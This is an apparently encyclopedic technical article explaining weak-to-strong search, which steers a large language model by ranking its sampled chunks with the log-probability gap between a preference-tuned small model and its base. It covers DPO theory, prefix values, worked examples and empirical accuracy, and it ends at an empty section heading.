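# Weak-to-strong search: guiding a large language model with the log-likelihood gap between two small ones

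## Guiding a large model with two small ones

Weak-to-strong search steers a large language model's output without changing the model. The large model writes several short continuations of a response, two much smaller models score them, and the large model carries on from the ones that scored best. The two small models are versions of the same model from just before and just after a round of training on human preferences. The score measures how much more probable the text is under the later version than under the earlier one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described the method in *Weak-to-Strong Search* in May 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

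Tuning a large model takes a lot of hardware and engineering time, and a developer may have to do it more than once because people want different things from a model. Tuning a small model takes much less, and many tuned small models have already been published. Weak-to-strong search tries to use these small models to avoid tuning the large one.

### From token probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. After "The film was", a model might give "good" a probability of 0.4 and "long" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The next token is then sampled, which means it is drawn at random according to these probabilities, and added to the text. This repeats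 until the model draws a special token that ends the response.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. This product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. For a hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each, it is about 10<sup>-30</sup>. So people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The same hundred tokens have a log-probability of about −69, and a value closer to zero means a more probable text.

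Two models will usually give the same text different log-probabilities, and weak-to-strong search runs on that difference. Suppose the tuned small model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the untuned one gives them 0.25, 0.4 and 0.1. The products are 0.06 and 0.01. The tuned model makes the text six times as probable, and the log-ratio score is ln 6, about 1.79. The middle token adds nothing, because the two models agree about it. In the notation of the papers, with *x* for the prompt and *y* for the response, the score is

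$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the tuned small model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the untuned one. The large model gets the symbol $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and it does not appear in the score at all.

### What preference tuning does to a model

After pretraining alone, a model only continues the text it is given. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

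That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token and so picks up their format. The model is then trained on preferences. People, or a model standing in for them, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores any finished answer. A second round of training then pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers.

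It must not push too far. The goal has two parts, reward and staying close to a reference model, which is a saved copy of the language model from before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the text the tuned model writes. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals the average log-ratio score of the tuned model's own output, where each text's score is the log of how much more probable the tuned model makes it than the reference does.

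Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and a tuned model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two models agreed, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the tuned model always answered A. Now suppose A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, and the divergence penalty has weight β = 1. The reference model gets an average reward of 0.5 with no penalty. A model that always answers A gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69, which leaves 0.31, less than the reference model's score. The best tuned model gives A a probability of about 0.73 and scores 0.62 after the penalty.

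Real reward models make mistakes, so the penalty is useful in a way that a toy example with a correct reward doesn't show. Without it, training can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit those mistakes (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes a related point, that a reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it learned from, and the penalty keeps the language model producing that kind of text. The penalty also keeps the answers varied.

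The 2023 paper's own contribution, direct preference optimization or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Go back to the best compromise between A and B. The log-ratio score of A is ln(0.73/0.5), about 0.38, and that of B is ln(0.27/0.5), about −0.62. The gap between them is 1, the same as the gap in reward. This holds in general. At the optimum, the reward of a response equals β times its log-ratio score, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels whenever one compares two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train on the comparisons directly. Writing *s* for the log-ratio score, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, DPO minimizes

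$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\, s(y_l)\right)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the rejected one's.

Anyone who has a DPO-tuned model and the copy from before tuning therefore also has a reward function: the difference between the log-probabilities the two models assign to a response. This reward is an estimate, because real training uses limited data and never quite reaches the optimum, but it requires no further training.

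### Searching instead of training

Another way to align a model is to leave its weights unchanged and use extra computation while it answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls this inference-time alignment and frames the problem as getting a good response from many candidates with only an imperfect measure of quality as a guide.

Best-of-N is the simplest approach. The model writes N complete responses, a reward function scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. This wastes computation, though, because the model finishes every response before any can be rejected, even one that went wrong in its first sentence. The method is also limited to the N responses the model wrote. If one response in a hundred has the wanted quality, sixteen attempts will include such a response about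 15% of the time.

Beam search prunes earlier, while responses are still partial. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) defines it as keeping a handful of partial responses, extending each, and retaining the most probable results. It has a poor reputation for open-ended writing; *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it yields similar outputs for different prompts and that conversational systems have largely abandoned it. But much of this criticism concerns ranking partial texts by the writing model's own probability, as ordinary beam search does, and the same procedure can use any other score.

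The search could rank candidates by reward, but a preference reward is available only for complete responses, because the reward model learned from people's comparisons of finished answers. Twenty tokens in, there is no reward to rank the candidates by. There are also too many candidates to complete and score them all, since two plausible choices at each of a hundred positions make about 10<sup>30</sup> possible responses. One option is to treat the whole response as a single choice, which is best-of-N again. Another is to train a value function, a separate model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Zhou and colleagues object that this can be as hard as fine-tuning the large model, which the search was supposed to avoid.

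In weak-to-strong search, the large model generates candidate text and the two small models score it. Starting from the prompt, the large model samples several candidate chunks, each a fixed number of tokens long. Each small model then computes the log-probability of the response so far plus the new chunk, given the prompt. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the log-ratio score. The search keeps the highest-scoring partial responses, the large model samples new chunks from each, and the process repeats until the responses are complete. Because the score is a sum over tokens, it can be computed for an unfinished response, and in theory it also indicates how good the finished response is likely to be.

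In weak-to-strong search, two models share the role that the reference model plays in the training objective. The small untuned model is the baseline in the score, and the large model is the one the output should stay close to. The search needs no explicit KL penalty to keep it close. It samples every chunk from the large model and chooses among only a few samples, so the output cannot differ much from what the large model would have written on its own.

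### What a user needs

A user needs a matched pair of small models and must be able to run both and get the log-probability each assigns to a given text. Some pairs are public. Zhou and colleagues used zephyr-7b-beta with mistral-7b-sft-beta, the model it started from, and tulu-2-dpo-7b with tulu-2-7b. For two narrower tasks, writing positive movie reviews and summarizing text, they made their own pairs from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They first fine-tuned it on both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, then applied DPO. The untuned model in all their experiments had therefore been through supervised fine-tuning. They left open whether a model that had only been pretrained could be used instead for other kinds of tuning.

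The user must also be able to give the large model a half-written response and sample continuations of it. Text-completion interfaces allow this by design, but chat interfaces that accept only complete turns do not directly support it.

The search needs no access to the large model's weights, logits or log-probabilities, so it works on a model offered only through an API that returns plain text. Zhou and colleagues used it to steer OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The large and small models need not share a vocabulary, because the chunk can pass between them as text, which the small models split into their own tokens. The search also doesn't require training a separate reward model or value function, and the same two small models can guide several large models.

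### Where the method came from

Using a pair of small models to guide a larger one goes back at least to *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021). They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic internet comments and another on toxic ones, and at every token added the difference between the two models' logits to the logits of the model they wanted to steer. Without guidance, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 52% of a set of harmless prompts. With guidance, this rate fell to about 12%, and the smallest guides did as well as the largest. The method also reduced the rate from 51.5% to 11.1% for GPT-3 Ada, which was then available only through an interface that returned the top 100 log-probabilities per token.

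Liu and colleagues also tested a variant that bears on why the pair has to match. They dropped the non-toxic model and contrasted the toxic one with the large model itself. Toxicity fell less, to 19%, and the text became clearly less fluent. They attributed this to a poorer contrast. Subtraction cancels what the two models have in common, so if they differ in size as well as in training, the signal also includes the difference in size.

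Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning later applied the same arithmetic to instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models. Adding logits at each token still requires the large model's logits and a shared vocabulary.

The second ingredient was a token-level theory of DPO. The original derivation treated a whole response as one choice. In April 2024, *From r to Q*, by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, redid it with each token as a separate choice, so that comparing the tuned and untuned models gives a reward at each token. The paper also tested beam search on a DPO-tuned model with 2.8 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, five beams improved the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam, but with more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate dropped. The search ran over the tuned model's own text. Zhou and colleagues, who describe the theory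 as concurrent work that they build on, instead used a large model to generate the text and the small pair to score it.

The name comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels written by a model at the level of GPT-2, including its mistakes. On language tasks, the resulting model typically performed about halfway between the weak supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that favoured confident predictions closed nearly 80% of that gap. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answer people prefer.

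Zhou and colleagues call their search an instance of weak-to-strong generalization because the small tuned models write worse answers than most of the large models they improve. (The underlying algorithm, chunk-level beam search, works with a pair of any size; they call it "weak-to-strong search" when the pair is smaller than the model it guides.) Like Burns and colleagues in their work on weak-to-strong generalization, they hope that the strong model already has the ability and that a weak signal is enough to draw it out. But the term fits the search only loosely. Burns and colleagues train the strong model, which can learn the supervisor's errors, and they use "generalization" for what it gets right beyond its labels. The search doesn't train the large model, so when a mistake by the small pair discards a good chunk or keeps a bad one, it affects only that response.

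## Scoring an unfinished response

Weak-to-strong search has to rank fragments of a few dozen tokens, which have no preference reward of their own. Zhou and colleagues argue that the log-ratio score can still rank them. They show that if the small model is perfectly tuned, the score of an unfinished response measures its prefix value, apart from a constant. The prefix value is the expected quality of the finished response.

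### The reward of a finished response

For a single prompt *x*, the two parts of the tuning objective, reward and divergence penalty, fit into one average over the responses that the model π writes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The best possible model has a closed form. Take the untuned model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

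$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To check that nothing beats this model, solve the equation for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and put that back into the objective. The untuned model's probabilities cancel, and what remains is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the optimum, and the most that any model can earn on this prompt, after the penalty, is β log *Z*(*x*). Call this amount the prompt value, *V*(*x*).

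For a finished response, then, the log-ratio score equals the reward minus the prompt value, divided by β.

### Splitting the score into tokens

The score is a sum over tokens, so one can compute it for just the first twenty, say, but it is harder to show that this partial sum is informative. In most search problems it would be a poor guide, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that beam search is short-sighted because the reward accumulated halfway correlates poorly with the final total.

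Their answer, which follows *From r to Q* by Rafailov and colleagues, treats every token as a separate decision. The reward for each token is zero until the last one, the special token that ends the response, which receives the whole of *r*. Now define the prefix value *V*(*x*, *y*′) of an unfinished response *y*′ as the average reward the perfectly tuned model would get by finishing it, minus β times the divergence it would still run up along the way. (In their main text, Zhou and colleagues describe this quantity simply as the expected final reward. Their appendix includes the future penalty, and the algebra needs it.)

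At each position the tuned model's choice of token has the same closed form as before, with the value of the resulting prefix in place of the reward. Taking logarithms gives, for every token except the last,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response before token *t* and $y_{\le t}$ is the response with token *t* added. For the last token, the reward *r* replaces the first value on the right. Each token's contribution is the change in value it causes.

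When these contributions are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they all cancel. Only the two ends of the sum survive:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{V(x,y') - V(x)}{\beta} & \text{if } y' \text{ is unfinished} \\[2ex] \dfrac{r(x,y') - V(x)}{\beta} & \text{if } y' \text{ is finished} \end{cases}$$

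Every candidate in a search answers the same prompt, so *V*(*x*) lowers all their scores by the same amount. Dividing by a positive β also preserves their order, so the user can rank them without knowing either number. Finished and unfinished responses are scored on the same scale, so the search can keep both when some candidates end early. Scores from different prompts can't be compared directly because each prompt has its own unknown *V*(*x*), so no fixed score marks a good answer.

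One way to read the result is that the log-ratio assigns parts of the final reward before the response ends, as soon as a token makes a good or bad ending more likely. Rafailov and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward this way changes neither the best model nor the preferences between complete responses. They also examined the per-token rewards in the DPO-tuned summarizer they used for beam search. One test summary described a job applicant who had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level post. They changed the offer to 250,000 and the post to a management position. The per-token rewards changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. This matches the theory, though they present it as a qualitative observation on a few examples.

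### A worked example

Suppose responses are two tokens long. The first token is G or B, and the second is + or −. The untuned small model gives each option a probability of 0.5. The rewards are 2 for G+, 0 for G−, and 1 for both B+ and B−. With β set to 1, the normalizer *Z* is the average of e², e⁰, e¹ and e¹, about 3.46, so the prompt value is ln 3.46, or about 1.24.

| Text | Reward or prefix value | Untuned probability | Tuned probability | Log-ratio score |
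|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1.43 | 0.50 | 0.61 | +0.19 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.24 |
| G+ | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.53 | +0.76 |
| G− | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.07 | −1.24 |
| B+ | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| B− | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.24 |

Each score is the value in the second column minus 1.24. The search computes the same score as the log of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's.

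After one token, G scores higher than B, even though the untuned model would average a reward of 1 from either. The perfectly tuned model follows G with + about 88% of the time, so its average reward from G is 1.76. Subtracting a penalty of 0.33 for departing from the untuned model's even split leaves 1.43.

B's score is negative even though its reward is exactly average, so a negative score doesn't mean a response is bad. Rafailov and colleagues show that this is normal, because the average log-ratio over text the untuned model writes is minus a divergence and so can't be above zero.

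The prefix value can also be written using only the untuned model's continuations:

$$V(x,y') = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y')}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

This is a kind of average that gives extra weight to the best endings. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that it lies between the plain mean of the possible rewards and their maximum. It approaches the mean as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. After G, the mean is 1 and the maximum is 2. The prefix value is 1.05 with β = 10, 1.43 with β = 1, and 1.93 with β = 0.1.

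Yuan and colleagues count this as a strength. A plain mean underrates a promising start when the model finishing it rarely finds the right ending, while a maximum overrates a start that has a single lucky ending. But DPO usually runs with a small β. Zhou and colleagues used 0.1 for the pairs they trained themselves, and Yuan and colleagues used 0.05. With β at 0.1, an ending that the untuned model would write once in a million tries still guarantees that the prefix's value is at most 1.4 below that ending's reward. Under the preference model behind DPO, a reward gap of 1.4 means people choose the higher-reward answer about 80% of the time. The score can therefore be very optimistic about a prefix, and whether that is harmful depends on which model writes the rest.

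### The large model writes the rest

In weak-to-strong search, neither small model finishes the response. Suppose the large model in the example follows G with − 90% of the time. The expected reward is then 0.2 for G and 1 for B. G still gets the higher score, because the calculation uses no information about the large model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not be able to reach the value in their proof, and offer it as an approximation of how good a prefix is in the long run.

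The search is partly protected because it selects among continuations instead of accepting the first one. If it keeps only G and samples four continuations, it finds at least one + with probability 34%, for an expected reward of 0.69. With seven continuations, the expected reward passes 1 and G becomes the better choice. The optimistic score is therefore partly justified when the search samples enough continuations at the next step, but not when the large model almost never writes the good ending.

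A finished response doesn't have this problem, because its score is its reward minus a constant. The table's figures for G+ and G− are therefore correct regardless of what the large model tends to write. The error can make the search discard a good prefix, but it cannot make the search choose the wrong response from the finished candidates that remain, so keeping more than one prefix helps. If the search in the example keeps both G and B and samples four continuations of each, it returns G+ when it finds one and B otherwise, for an expected reward of 1.34.

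### Imperfect tuning

The other assumption is that the tuned small model is exactly optimal for the reward people care about. No real model is, but part of the argument holds without this assumption. Yuan and colleagues show that the formula for the prefix value holds for any two language models, if one defines the reward of a finished response as β times its log-ratio. This is because the tuned model's probability for a prefix is the sum of its probabilities for all the ways of finishing it, so the score of the prefix has to be consistent with the scores of its endings.

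This means that even a badly tuned pair of models gives each prefix a value consistent with *some* reward. Good tuning makes that reward resemble people's preferences. The result also doesn't depend on DPO. Yuan and colleagues obtained usable scores with several other training losses, including ordinary cross-entropy, which needs only a right-or-wrong label on each response, not pairs of responses. This is useful to someone who has to make a pair of small models from scratch.

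Consistency does not guarantee good pruning, because a pair can rank every finished response correctly and still misrank unfinished ones. With the same four responses, an imperfect tuned model might give G a probability of 0.48, follow it with + 70% of the time, and split B evenly. Its scores for finished responses are then 0.30 for G+, 0.04 for B+ and B−, and −0.55 for G−, which is the correct order. After one token, however, G scores −0.04 and B scores +0.04, which is the wrong way round. A prefix score is an average, so it depends on the distances between rewards, and the model has those wrong even though it has the order right.

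### How well the score ranks real responses

Experiments are needed to show how close real pairs come to the ideal. Rafailov and colleagues left this question open in the original DPO paper. They found early signs that DPO-tuned models handled unfamiliar prompts about as well as models tuned by reinforcement learning, and called for a fuller study.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested how well the log-ratio identifies preferred answers. From each of three instruction-tuned models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, they trained a separate reward model and a DPO-tuned model on the same human or AI preferences. They then counted how often the reward model's score and the DPO-tuned model's log-ratio were higher for the preferred answer. On held-out data from the training source, the two were about equally accurate,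 with the separate reward model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources, the separate reward model was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the log-ratio's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at worst.

In one test, Lin and colleagues used Gemma 2B to score answers from a larger model, Llama 3 8B, which is close to what happens in weak-to-strong search. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and GPT-4 marked the better answer in each pair. The log-ratio was again less accurate than the separate reward model. They also used each scorer to label new data for two further rounds of DPO, then measured how often a judge preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-4's, corrected for length. Labels from the separate reward model raised this rate from 10.1% to 13.9%, while labels from the log-ratio raised it only to 11.1%.

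The log-ratio does worse than a separate reward model, even though both start from the same network and learn from the same comparisons. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute this to the log-ratio's greater dependence on wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which largely reflects meaning. The log-ratio is a sum of terms for particular tokens, so training that raises the score of one answer may not raise the score of another that says the same thing in different words, and can even lower it.

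A deliberately small experiment demonstrated this. Each prompt was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training data contained four answers expressing agreement, marked as preferred, and four expressing disagreement. Both scorers learned these preferences perfectly. On paraphrases of the same eight answers, the separate reward model was still right every time, while the log-ratio was right about 2% of the time, much worse than guessing.

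Eight answers make for an extreme case. Razin and colleagues also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary datasets, with less drastic results. A scorer that guesses would get 0.5:

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat answers | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
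| General chat | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Maths | Held-out maths answers | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Maths | Maths answers from another dataset | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

In the chat setting, the log-ratio was ten points behind even on held-out data, where Lin and colleagues had found a tie. The two studies used different models and training sets, and it isn't clear which explains the disagreement. Moving from chat to maths and code favoured the log-ratio by ten points. So the log-ratio isn't simply worse, but its scores depend heavily on phrasing. This is a problem for the search because a large model with its own way of writing supplies every candidate, and several candidates may make the same point in different words.

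Another result from Razin and colleagues suggests that a small model's poor writing is not, by itself, a reason to distrust its scores, which is encouraging for weak-to-strong search. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on preferences between routes through a graph, where a valid route visits every point once and returns to the start. The log-ratio distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new graphs, yet the tuned model never produced a valid route. This is possible because the score depends on the ratio between the tuned and untuned models' probabilities, not on how large those probabilities are. If the untuned model writes correct answers once in a million tries and the tuned model writes them twice in a million, each correct answer can score ln 2, or 0.69, even though both models almost always fail.

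### Evidence on partial responses

These tests all scored complete answers. Most of the evidence on partial answers comes from mathematics, where researchers want to score each step of a solution and where correct steps are easier to define than good prose.

Yuan and colleagues trained model pairs from Llama 3.1 8B on 33,000 maths problems with eight sampled solutions each, labelling only whether the final answer was right. They then used the log-ratio of each step to choose among up to 64 solutions per problem, ranking each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Using less than 1/38 of the training data, this beat their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels every step by sampling many continuations from it. Adding step labels to their own training did not improve the results further.

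But they were choosing among finished solutions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that such results don't prove the step scores are right. Models often reach a correct answer through faulty steps, and a scorer that misses the faults still does well on this kind of test. The paper recommends testing the steps separately.

Results on tests of that kind are less favorable. ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first mistake in a worked solution, with results from 0 to 100. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a DPO-trained log-ratio averaged 23.2 when it scored everything up to the current step and 27.8 when it scored the current step alone. Weak-to-strong search uses the version with the lower result, the sum over the whole prefix.

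Part of that weakness probably doesn't carry over to the search. To flag a mistake, the scorer compares a score with a fixed threshold, but the score of a whole prefix contains the unknown prompt value *V*(*x*), which varies from problem to problem. The search only compares candidates for the same prompt, so *V*(*x*) cancels. It also cancels in the score of a single step, which is the difference between two prefix values, and this may be why single-step scoring did better. Even so, 27.8 is a low score for locating errors. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports 43.2 for another DPO-trained log-ratio, but with a scoring rule and threshold selected for each model, so the two figures aren't comparable. The 43.2 is an average of scores that fall from 72.1 on grade-school problems to 26.7 on olympiad-level ones.

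There is less evidence for ordinary text, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, compared scorers inside the chunk-level search itself, on film reviews and summaries. The log-ratio improved the results less than a trained value function did.

### Choosing and checking a pair

The untuned model has to be the exact model that the tuning started from. With any other model, even one of the same size, the score also reflects differences unrelated to reward. In the toy example, suppose the user pairs the tuned model with a model that writes G 80% of the time. G then scores ln(0.61/0.8), or −0.28, and B scores ln(0.39/0.2), or +0.68, so the ranking flips even though the tuned model is still perfect.

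For a model tuned in two stages, the baseline is normally the version after supervised fine-tuning and before preference training. Using the raw pretrained model instead mixes the effects of both stages.

Leaving out the untuned model would save computation, and sometimes it reduces accuracy only slightly. Yuan and colleagues saw little or no loss in accuracy on maths when their scorer came from a model that had already been through preference training. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* likewise reports an average of 42.8 without the untuned model, against 43.2 with it. But individual results changed substantially, with the grade-school score falling from 72.1 to 57.7 and the score on the hardest set rising from 26.7 to 36.7. Without the subtraction, the score is the tuned model's log-probability, which is also higher for common text, and the link to the prefix value no longer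 holds.

The first check on a matched pair of models is its accuracy on complete responses. This is the share of preference pairs, none of them used to train either model, in which the preferred answer scores higher, with a tie counted as half. The table above uses the same measure, and a chat pair with an accuracy of about 0.65 would be typical of what Razin and colleagues found. With 1,000 comparisons, an accuracy of 0.65 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so telling apart two candidate pairs that differ by two or three points takes considerably more comparisons.

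The prompts should resemble the ones the system will receive. The answers should come from the large model if people or a trusted judge can compare them, because testing on the small pair's own kind of text is likely to overstate accuracy. Repeating the test with paraphrased answers shows how much accuracy depends on wording.

The score needs a separate check on prefixes, as the example with the imperfect tuned model showed. A quick way is to cut both answers in each preference pair after the same number of tokens and check whether the preferred answer's prefix scores higher. Cutting at the chunk length the search will use, and then at multiples of it, shows how early the score becomes informative. The results will look poor for short prefixes even if the score is perfect, since an answer can start well and end badly. In the toy example, G+ and G− have the same first token, so no scorer could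 separate them at that point.

A better version of the test has the large model finish two beginnings for the same prompt several times each, and a trusted reward model or judge grade the results. It then checks whether the beginning with the higher log-ratio score also has the higher average grade, which is what the search depends on. This would expose a large model that habitually follows G with −, which no test on the small models alone can do. It needs more compute, since with eight continuations of each beginning, every comparison takes sixteen full responses from the large model. However, a few hundred comparisons are enough to reveal a score that is close to guessing. A pair of small models that ranks complete responses well but fails on prefixes can still choose the winner in best-of-N, which involves no pruning.

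## Running the search and choosing its settings

Given a suitable pair of small models, the search is a short loop with three settings. W is the number of partial responses the search keeps, K is the number of chunks the large model samples to continue each one, and L is the length of a chunk in tokens.

### The algorithm

The pseudocode that Zhou and colleagues give for chunk-level beam search is thirteen lines long. In words:

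1. Start with W empty responses to the prompt.
2. For each unfinished response, sample K chunks of L tokens from the large model and append each chunk to its own copy of the response. Carry finished responses over unchanged.
3. Compute the log-ratio score of every resulting response, from its first token to its last.
4. Keep the W responses with the highest scores and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all W responses are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

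The W empty responses are identical, so in the first round the large model just samples WK chunks from the prompt. Here is a made-up run with W = K = 2:

| Round | Response extended | Scores after extension | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the prompt alone | 1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.9 | 1.2 and 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5, 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.6, 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.9, 1.1 | neither |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.9 (finished), 2.2 | both |
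| 4 | 2.9 (finished) | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.5, 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 (finished) | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 (finished), 2.1 | 3.3 |

The search returns the response that scores 3.3. This response began with a chunk that ranked second in round one, at 0.9. With W = 1, the search would have kept only the chunk that scored 1.2 and would not have found this response.

Scoring from the first token matters whenever W is above 1. In round three, one chunk raised a response's score from 1.5 to 1.9, a gain of 0.4, while another chunk raised a different response's score from 2.6 to 2.9, a gain of 0.3. A search that scored only the newest chunk would have preferred the first response, even though its total score was much lower. With W = 1, all candidates share the same earlier text, so scoring only the newest chunk gives the same ranking.

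The table also shows how quickly a beam of two responses can lose its variety. After round three, both remaining responses descend from the same round-two response, and the branch from the response that scored 1.2 is gone.

The search can also discard a finished response that scores higher than the one it eventually returns. Suppose it keeps two candidates, a finished response that scores 2.0 and an unfinished one whose two extensions score 2.3 and 2.1. The extensions take both places, and the finished response is dropped. If the extensions then end at 1.5 and 1.0, the search returns the response that scores 1.5. Storing the best finished response separately would prevent this with almost no overhead, but the published algorithm doesn't do it.

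With W set to 1, an application can show the user each chunk as soon as the search chooses it, because the choice is final. With a larger W, the leading response may change, so only the opening that all surviving responses share is safe to display.

### The limiting cases

Chunk-level beam search becomes a more familiar method at some extreme settings. If W = 1, K = N and a chunk can be as long as the response, the search takes only one round and is the same as best-of-N with the log-ratio as its reward.

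Setting K to 1 also gives best-of-N. Each of the W responses then gets a single continuation, so step 4 keeps all W of them, and none is discarded until the last line selects the best one. W = 16, K = 1 is therefore best-of-16 whatever the chunk length, which will be useful for reading the 2024 results. With W = K = 1, the large model writes one response as usual.

At the other extreme, L = 1 and K is so large that the search tries every token in the vocabulary at every step. This is ordinary token-level beam search, with the log-ratio in place of the text's probability. The large model no longer affects the choice, because every token is a candidate, however unlikely it is under that model. Suppose the tuned small model gives some odd token a probability of 0.0001 and the untuned one gives it 0.000001. Its score is ln 100, or about 4.6, while a sensible word with a probability of 0.5 under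 the tuned model and 0.25 under the untuned one scores only ln 2, or about 0.69. The search would choose the odd token, even though all three models give it a very low probability.

Zhou and colleagues note that a token-level search would need an explicit penalty for diverging from the large model. That penalty is hard to add when the models have different vocabularies, and impossible when an API doesn't expose the large model's log-probabilities. Sampling a few chunks from the large model avoids the need for a penalty, because tokens that are unlikely under that model almost never appear among the candidates.

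The useful settings lie between these extremes, where the search can drop a bad response before it is complete. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes blockwise best-of-K, which is the same loop with W = 1 and a trained prefix scorer instead of two small language models. In one illustration, the model writes four continuations of four tokens each, the scorer picks the one with the most positive sentiment, and the model continues from that one.

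The search's advantage over best-of-N comes from combining choices made at successive points in the response. Ten rounds with K = 4 sample 40 chunks, as much text as four complete responses, but choosing among four chunks in each round selects one of 4<sup>10</sup> possible paths, about a million. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that blockwise selection generally achieves a similar balance of reward and drift with a tenth as many samples as best-of-N. Selection during writing can also rescue a response that selection at the end cannot. Chegini and Feizi (2026) argue in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* that in mathematics, once a small model has committed to wrong reasoning in every sample, no scorer can correct it. Their scorer is the stronger model, the reverse of weak-to-strong search, but the same argument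 for selecting during writing applies.

### From the large model's text to the small models' scores

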